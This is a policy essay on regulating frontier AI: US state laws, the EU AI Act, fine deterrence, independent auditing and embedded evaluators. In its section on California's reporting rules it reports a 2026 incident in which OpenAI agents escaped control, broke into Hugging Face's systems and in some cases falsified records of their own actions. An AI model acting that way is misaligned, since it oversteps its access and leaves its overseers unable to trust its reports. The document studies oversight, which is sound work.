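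The RAISE Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess these companies and publish annual reports. A permanent office may notice missing or weak documents sooner than an attorney general with many other responsibilities. As in California, companies write their own frameworks. The act has no whistleblower chapter, so employees rely on New York's general labour law. That law protects workers, including contractors and former employees, who report violations or substantial dangers to public safety, so in some respects it covers more people than SB 53's special protections.

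The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about violations or substantial dangers to public safety.

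### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every such company must publish a summary of the content used to train its model and have a copyright policy. Most must also give information to businesses that build on the model and keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

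The act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must also evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

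The act gives little detail on how to do this, and the code of practice supplies much of it. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and use independent outside evaluators unless certain exceptions apply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the act in some other way.

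The European rules leave companies less discretion than SB 53 does, but they give the public less information. Under the code, companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office sees much more. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. None of the three American state agencies that receive these companies' reports is known for testing frontier models.

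Whistleblower protection is also broader in the EU, where the whistleblower directive covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the public is in imminent danger.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, powers that a disclosure law alone would not give it.

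### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

Mission Local reported that on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53. The attack had looked like the kind of event the law was written for. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

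| Incident that a developer must report | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | The agents broke into another company's systems, and there were no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of causes, but the known damage was nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion |
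| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records of their own actions |

The first three clearly do not fit, mainly because nobody was hurt. The fourth is closer. It excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is a narrower exclusion than Goyal and colleagues imply when they describe SB 53 as covering model behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion may not apply.

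Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its finding that some agents had falsified their records. That finding might have changed the answer, but every case METR found was small, and OpenAI could argue that none showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI filed a report later, the public might not know, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law.

#### A definition that would have covered it

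The gap comes partly from a choice by lawmakers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened California's bill after lobbying by the technology industry. California limited hacking reports to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time, the RAISE Act, covered potential serious harm. That version covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. New York has since moved closer to California's approach, so its law may not cover a similar attack in 2027.

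A simple amendment would require a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model, including during training or testing, and the model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company. The attack meets both conditions, and nobody would have to estimate its damage or decide whether the agents had intended to deceive anyone. Adding property damage to the existing rule on loss of control would be less reliable, because the company could dispute whether a break-in had damaged anything.

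A broader definition of a reportable incident would produce more reports. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state could ask for prompt reports when a model reaches someone else's systems, and a quarterly list of escapes that stayed inside the company. The list would be useful because a series of contained escapes can warn of the next serious one.

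Europe's code of practice already comes closer to this definition. Its signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning about them. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released publicly on 9 July.

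#### What a report would have added

However well a law defines an incident, a company can report only the incidents it knows about. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

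*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked California to make SB 53 require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained and evaluated. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill the year before. Its proposal could also burden competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that smaller companies may find the costs harder to absorb. That is a reason to consider which companies should have to comply, but it does not make the monitoring less useful.

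The state would have learned little from a mandatory report. On the reporting form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The public would have received only anonymised, combined information in an annual report, which the office must produce from January 2027. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and METR's investigation revealed far more. The advantage of a legal duty is that a company must report even incidents it would prefer to keep quiet.

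### When a fine deters

A company that cared only about money would follow a rule when the expected fine exceeded what it could gain by breaking the rule. If *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain, the condition for deterrence is:

*p* × *F* > *G*

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes.

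Now suppose the company could release a model a week early by skipping a safety test promised in its framework, and that doing so would raise that week's revenue by 1%. A week's revenue is about $960 million, so the company would gain almost $10 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

The EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion for the same company, or about 11 days of revenue.

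| Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1 million | 10.5 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 32 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| European Union: $1.5 billion | 11 days | About 0.7% |

California's maximum is also $1 million, but it applies to each violation. If the attorney general proved 20 separate violations, the fine could reach $20 million. The chance of punishment would then have to exceed 50% to deter the same $10 million gain.

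The European Commission may fine a company far less than the maximum, because it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If it imposed 1% of the maximum, or $15 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 67%. The 3% is based on the previous year's revenue, so the maximum is lower for a company that is growing quickly. If the company's revenue had been $25 billion the year before, the maximum would be $750 million.

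How much a company gains by breaking a duty depends on the duty. Publishing a framework costs little, and everyone can see if a company fails to do it, so even a small fine may be enough to make it comply. Delaying a release or monitoring every training run is expensive, and outsiders may never learn that the company failed to do it. OpenAI said that its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". State fines of $1 million are therefore better suited to enforcing paperwork than to enforcing expensive promises about a company's internal work.

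In the formula, doubling the chance of detection (*p*) deters as much as doubling the fine (*F*). Whistleblower protections, incident reports and inspections help with detection, and they also help officials fix a problem before it causes harm.

### Costs beyond the fine

A company that breaks the law can lose much more than the fine. If *L* is everything else it would lose if caught, the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*. With a 20% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine and a $10 million gain, *L* would have to exceed $49 million. That is about 0.1% of the company's annual revenue, so losing one large customer might be enough.

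Damage to a company's reputation can therefore matter more than the fine. An official finding that a company broke its own safety framework would give customers, investors and employees a clear reason to distrust it. The finding hurts the company only if they learn about the breach and have alternatives. Customers may keep using the best model despite a scandal, particularly if its competitors have had similar incidents.

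Officials can also use older laws with stronger remedies. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November 2026, California sued the company under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

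The state is seeking penalties and an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models. The unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations in one case. An injunction that slowed development could cost a company more than any of these fines, and violating one can lead to further penalties for contempt of court.

Private groups can also seek injunctions. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California over autonomous attacks by the companies' models and other losses of control. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be difficult for groups that were not attacked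 themselves.

Victims can also sue for compensation. Damages can grow with the harm, unlike a fine with a fixed maximum, so a company whose model disabled a hospital network could face claims far above $1 million. SB 53 leaves these older remedies in place, and a company's published framework might help a victim show which precautions the company considered necessary. But a victim has to find out who caused the harm and prove it in court, often using records that only the company has. Compensation is also a poor safeguard against the catastrophes SB 53 is mainly meant to prevent, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

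## Independent audits: who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to describe their safety work, but neither requires an independent auditor to check the description. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly look to AI evaluators to reduce serious risks, although evaluators usually work on behalf of the companies they audit. How far the public can trust an audit therefore depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

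### Why a hired auditor may be lenient

A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid the strict ones. Auditors who want work therefore benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if no company asks them for a false report. They can also charge less by checking less, since a company that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for a thorough audit.

Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a company and expects to keep the work for four more years. If a critical report makes the auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, it costs the auditor $800,000 on average. An auditor who cared only about money would report problems honestly only if the expected penalty for leniency were larger than that. The penalty would have to exceed $16 million if the chance of being caught were 5%, or $4 million if it were 20%.

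Auditors also have reasons to be strict, such as professional pride and the value of a good reputation, but these are not always strong enough. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, avoids part of this problem but still needs the company's permission to examine its next model.

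### The Gujarat experiment

The main experimental evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no auditor could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

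Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system, which made four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
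- **Payment:** A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
- **Repeat checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

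#### False reports

The researchers also repeated some readings taken under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings found that only 41% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat checks did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Its auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

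Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system increased the overall estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

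The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

#### Which change mattered

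Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment did not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat checks. With a flat fee and no checks, auditors could invent the readings and still be paid.

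The evidence about the bonuses is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but reports under the old system showed no similar jump.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment's strongest lesson for AI is that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, as well as on the auditor's character. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt safeguards that exist mainly on paper, because false reports were common in Gujarat even though it had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve and a severe penalty for cheating.

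The pollution results suggest that an audit changes a company's behaviour mainly when someone acts on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers of AI can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find.

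Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a large gap between two readings taken days apart suggested a false report. AI has no settled measure of safety, so two honest auditors who treated cheating differently could reach results as far apart as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bonus for accuracy would also be hard to design, because it might just reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checked them.

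Repeat checks could still work for narrower questions. A second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on the same model version, read the same transcripts, or confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. If the results differed, the two teams could compare their methods before anyone accused the auditor of dishonesty.

Random rechecks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor who completes few audits. If someone randomly rechecks 20% of an auditor's reports, and ten of those reports are false, there is an 89% chance that at least one false report will be rechecked. An AI auditor might complete only two audits a year, and if both reports were false, the chance would be 36%. It would therefore be better to recheck part of every AI audit than to recheck one audit in five.

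Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more wanted to join than the system could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If only four organisations could audit a company's biosecurity work and two had conflicts of interest, random assignment could only choose between the other two, and the company could try to win favour with both.

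### A proposal for auditing frontier companies

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

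The audit would cover the whole company, including internal models that a test of its public products would miss.

#### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level does not mean a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could detect |
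|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to important systems, safety documents, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Carelessness, and selective reporting of favourable results |
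| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, and tests of the computer hardware itself | Deliberate deception by a determined company |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $5 million in less than an hour, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. Finding enough qualified people and protecting secrets would probably be harder.

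In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026 and the higher levels during 2027, but only with significant investment.

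METR's study of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 came closer to AAL-2 in length and access to internal data, but it covered only one question. An AAL-2 auditor would also have to examine the company's safeguards and confirm that the model it tested was the one in use.

#### Keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that payment never depend on the result. They also recommend that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting and disclose their financial ties. People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They suggest an exception for scarce experts, who could work on a narrow technical part of an audit soon after leaving a company but could not lead the audit.

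An audit firm should also avoid depending too heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning threshold is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and charged them equally would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, though an auditor could stay below the usual threshold by also working for other kinds of clients.

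Even with these rules, the company would still choose and pay its auditor. The proposal therefore calls for research into other funding sources, such as insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. It does not recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. But at AAL-3, the funding would have to come from someone other than the audited company.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the work of financial auditors. The AI version could set standards, examine completed audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation.

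The paper proposes leaving most auditing to private organisations because governments struggle to hire enough experts and dividing the work prevents any one institution from having too much power. Several of its writers work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the field's growth.

### Embedded evaluation

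In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop, read internal discussions and talk to the people responsible for it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack shows why tests of a final version come too late. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. An evaluator outside the company would struggle to check this.

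#### The conditions in the open letter

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier company to embed several organisations with different expertise. It sets these conditions for their independence:

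- frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator
- the evaluator has no other significant business with those companies
- no payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds
- the evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest

Evaluators should also publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the letter also asks for evaluators to have access to the company's board, the same access to systems and data as an internal assessor, and protection from retaliation.

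Board access could be especially useful when executives have dismissed a warning, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator could have taken the warning directly to the board, although the board could also have ignored it.

#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

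Accenture already had a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff, according to eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025). Anthropic also said they would jointly invest in a centre at Accenture for designing new products based on Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, publishing the finding could make Accenture's own products harder to sell.

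Accenture's relationship with Anthropic appears to break the letter's condition about other significant business, but it may still satisfy Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it could do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it. The letter's condition is the better protection, because an evaluator can have a strong reason to please a client even if it doesn't depend on that client.

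There are still arguments for using Accenture. It knows how businesses use AI, and it can probably hire faster than a small nonprofit. By October, Anthropic was also working with METR and SecureBio and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. If these evaluators examined some of the same questions as Accenture, readers could see whether Accenture's findings were consistently milder.

OpenAI's four assessors include Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI presented its agreements with them as fulfilling the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

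#### Access and closeness

An evaluator who spends months inside a company may come to see problems as its staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own experiment, the new system still made the same auditors much more honest, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about evaluators who share an office with the staff they are assessing.

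Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at power plants. In the United States, the nuclear regulator employs these inspectors and limits how long they stay at one plant, and the plant's owner cannot replace them. An AI evaluator embedded under a voluntary agreement has similarly close contact with the company but lacks these protections.

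Keeping evaluators at a distance would also have drawbacks, since the Hugging Face investigators made some of their findings only because OpenAI gave them more access than it had first planned. Access seems useful enough to justify embedding evaluators, provided that someone outside checks their conclusions. The evaluators' employer could rotate them between companies, with a gap between placements to protect secrets, and a second team that had never worked inside the company could review the evidence before publication.

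Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This would make it easier for a second team to review the work. If a company claimed that its monitoring covered all internal use of a model, two teams could examine the same logs and reach a clear answer. But a company might avoid making claims about its worst problems, so evaluators would also need to be free to investigate their own questions.

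### Who the evaluators are close to

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety research.

Bak-Coleman traces some of these links. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, advised Transluce, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, when Transluce was starting. The chief executive of a third evaluator, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a charitable funder. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

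The forum's standard for independence, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment check misses people who recently left an AI company or are waiting for a job offer from one. It is weak on ties through family and friends, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using the promise of future access to influence a current evaluation.

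METR takes no money from frontier AI companies, and its spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Excluding everyone with a past connection to the companies might leave too few people who understand the systems.

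Donors also fund METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This funding makes it easier for METR to turn down a company's terms, but it makes the donors' interests more important.

The two complaints suggest different biases. Someone who hopes to work for an AI company, or whose spouse helps govern one, might be too lenient. Someone who shares effective altruists' concerns about catastrophic AI might exaggerate the danger or give less attention to other harms. METR's record does not clearly show either bias. It has published criticisms of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but has also agreed with companies that some of their models posed a low risk. This is reassuring, although outsiders cannot see what METR decided to leave out.

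Replacing these evaluators with large consultancies would swap social ties for commercial ones, as the Accenture case shows. It would be more useful to have several kinds of evaluators, disclose their ties in detail and exclude people from cases where they have a conflict of interest. An investigator could step aside if a close relative worked for the company or was discussing a senior role there. Evaluators could also agree not to take a job with a company for a year after assessing it.

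### Five ways to appoint an auditor

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice, as in the White House accord | The company | Usually the company | Mainly the company | The company |
| Statutory audit, as in Illinois from 2028 | Usually the company | Usually the company | The law, often together with the company's own framework | Usually the company, but it has to find a replacement |
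| Industry body | The body | Its member companies | The body, perhaps with government approval | The body |
| Licensed private verifiers | The company, from a list of licensed firms | The company | The government, or a verifier it has approved | The company can switch, and the government can revoke a licence |
| Government assignment | A regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The legislature or regulator | The regulator |

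#### Company choice

The White House accord relies on companies to choose their own auditors. This arrangement is the fastest to set up, and it lets a company pick an auditor who understands its systems. But it also gives the auditor the most reason to worry about losing the client.

Disclosure could reduce that worry. Public companies in the United States must announce when they change their financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. If AI companies did the same for safety auditors, they could still dismiss a strict one, but investors and journalists would know to ask why.

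#### Statutory audit

A law like Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to be audited. It also makes dismissing an auditor less attractive, because the company would have to hire another. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by requiring companies to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backed it in September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht.

But Gujarat's old system also required audits by law. A law can ensure that an audit takes place without ensuring that it is honest, particularly if the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois has until 2028 to deal with this, for example by setting strict independence rules and having the state repeat part of each audit.

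#### An industry body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, but FINRA's own staff examine them, so a broker cannot dismiss an examiner who finds a problem. A similar organisation for AI companies could hire specialists, share secure testing facilities and update its methods faster than a legislature could.

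FINRA's independence depends on features that an AI body might lack. US law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive a dispute with any one of them. If an AI body had six members that paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. The members could also agree on standards that they already meet but that smaller competitors would find expensive to meet.

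Elon Musk proposed a looser form of self-regulation, in which American and Chinese companies would test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models in 2025. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient. But deep access would reveal trade secrets to the people best able to use them, and two companies that expected to test each other again might go easy on each other.

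#### Licensed private verifiers

A government could license private verifiers and let companies choose among them. Verifiers would compete to develop better methods, and the government would need to closely supervise only the verifiers. Companies could switch verifiers if theirs were slow or incompetent.

Competition could also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat, even though the state had certified the auditors and could strike them off. Licensing is likely to work only if the government regularly repeats some of the verifiers' tests and revokes licences for poor work. If there are few verifiers, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence because the remaining firms might be unable to take on the extra audits.

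#### Government assignment

Having a regulator assign auditors is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with conflicts of interest, and choose one at random where possible. A levy on company revenue could pay the fee. At 0.01%, it would raise $5 million a year from a company with $50 billion in revenue, which might be enough for an AAL-3 audit.

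A government can also have conflicts of interest. After its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic could reasonably fear that officials would choose a hostile auditor. Random selection, an independent agency and a right to object to an auditor with a specific conflict would each reduce this risk. The government would also need staff who could judge which auditors were qualified, and the turnover at CAISI shows that it may struggle to keep them.

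A regulator could start by assigning only part of the work. The company would choose its main auditor, who would need deep knowledge of its systems, and the regulator would choose a second team to repeat a sample of the tests and review the main conclusions. The second team could be small, and the company would not be able to dismiss it. The main auditor would know that someone else was going to check its work. The auditors in Gujarat knew this only after the researchers changed the system.

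## Who can delay or stop a release

An auditor's finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if someone with the power to hold the model back acts on it. In the United States, the company that built the model has nearly all of that power. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, and three bills in Congress would give the US government a similar power.

### Who decides inside the company

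OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, first reviews the model's safeguards. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but the leadership can reject the recommendation.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The same leaders judge whether they have sufficiently minimized the risks.

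When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's Safety and Security Committee would have authority to halt a release. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI abolished that authority, but they cannot make the committee use it.

Some employees can pause training or testing without waiting for executives. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the training or testing.

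Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and whether its plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the risk anyway. In other cases the board could still overrule the chief executive, but it might not hear about the decision until afterwards.

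Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, leaves the release decision to internal governance bodies. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", these bodies must find the company's case for the model's safety adequate before general release.

All of these people work for the company or sit on its board. They usually know more about the model than any outsider, but most of them are responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

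### How the promises to stop have changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic kept this commitment in October 2024 but made it more flexible. It replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also allowed six months of improvements to accumulate between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get around its safeguards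 than to steal the weights.

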